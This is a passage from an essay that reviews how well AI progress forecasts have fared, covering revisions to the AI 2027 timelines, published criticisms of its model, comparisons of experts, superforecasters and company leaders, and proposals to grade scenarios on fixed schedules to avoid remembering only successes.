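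- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

The November revision relies heavily on one estimate from METR. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7, a rate the story doesn't reach until five months later. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI alone would be multiplying the speed of progress by only about 1.2.

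### Criticisms of *AI 2027*

Some of the strongest criticism concerns the model behind the dates. In 2025 the blogger titotal pointed out that a published graph of how quickly AI would master longer tasks didn't match the model that supposedly produced it. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge the error. Real progress on these tasks ran at 104% of the pace in a central projection from the model but 66% of the pace in the faulty graph, so the forecast can look accurate or much too fast depending on which curve is used.

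Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear how long a task AI must be able to finish before it can automate programming. Researchers also disagree about whether progress on long tasks will keep accelerating, and their answers lead to very different predicted dates. The three have since added methods that use revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

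FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped produce the original forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Readers of the story alone would not have known about this disagreement. The story also used its authors' most likely date, which was earlier than their median.

Finally, the authors graded their own work, though they reported misses as well as successes and published a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions so others can check them. Early successes on revenue and programming are weak evidence about whether the later events that made the story famous, including the arrival of superintelligence, will happen.

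### Who expected too little

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have made quite accurate forecasts.

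The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, was around 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, but now thinks AI did it in September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

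Todd's own early forecasts were too slow, mainly because Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue and didn't fully appreciate that low test scores tend to grow by multiples rather than by equal amounts. If a score has risen from 10% to 20%, adding ten points each time gives 40% after two more steps, while doubling each time gives 80%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. The forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40% and the score was 40.7%, but the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. By September 2026, the FrontierMath score had risen to 94%. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

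Scenario ranges based on what people expect can be too narrow. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was higher than most. A scenario builder who used the panel's typical answers as the middle of the range, and doubled them for the fast scenario, would still have missed the actual result. Workshop participants allowed to vote out futures they found implausible would probably have rejected the ones closest to what happened. Including lay participants could make this worse, because the public usually expected less progress than experts did.

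Scenario builders can still ask lay people and experts how society might respond to AI, but they should set the upper limit on AI capability separately. At least one scenario should go well beyond what participants find plausible. Forecasts of jobs and growth have held up, so they shouldn't get the same correction. The record also covers only eighteen months, and many of the errors may share a cause, so they shouldn't count as dozens of independent failures.

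### The danger of remembering only successes

People still discuss Shell's oil scenarios and *What 2026 Looks Like* largely because they did well. Suppose 100 people each publish a story about AI, and each story has a 5% chance of looking impressively accurate five years later. On average, five stories will look accurate, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Someone who reads only the successes will overestimate both the writers' skill and the value of the method.

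Choosing only bold claims can make AI seem overhyped, the opposite of the impression Todd's readers would get. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as correct, a prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses included claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is also so small that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

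The two lists also show that different graders can grade similar predictions differently. The ledger marks the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. *AI 2027* made a similar claim, that AI would function "more like employees" in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it as fairly accurate.

One safeguard is to grade all forecasts and scenarios on a fixed schedule. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts that its publisher will assess the following year, as it does with every edition. Scenario researchers could similarly choose their sample before they know the results, for example every AI scenario set that a national government published between 2015 and 2020. They would also have to set the grading rules in advance and have people outside the original teams apply them. They could start with the Singapore set, since its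 final year is nearly over and few people outside Singapore are likely to remember it.
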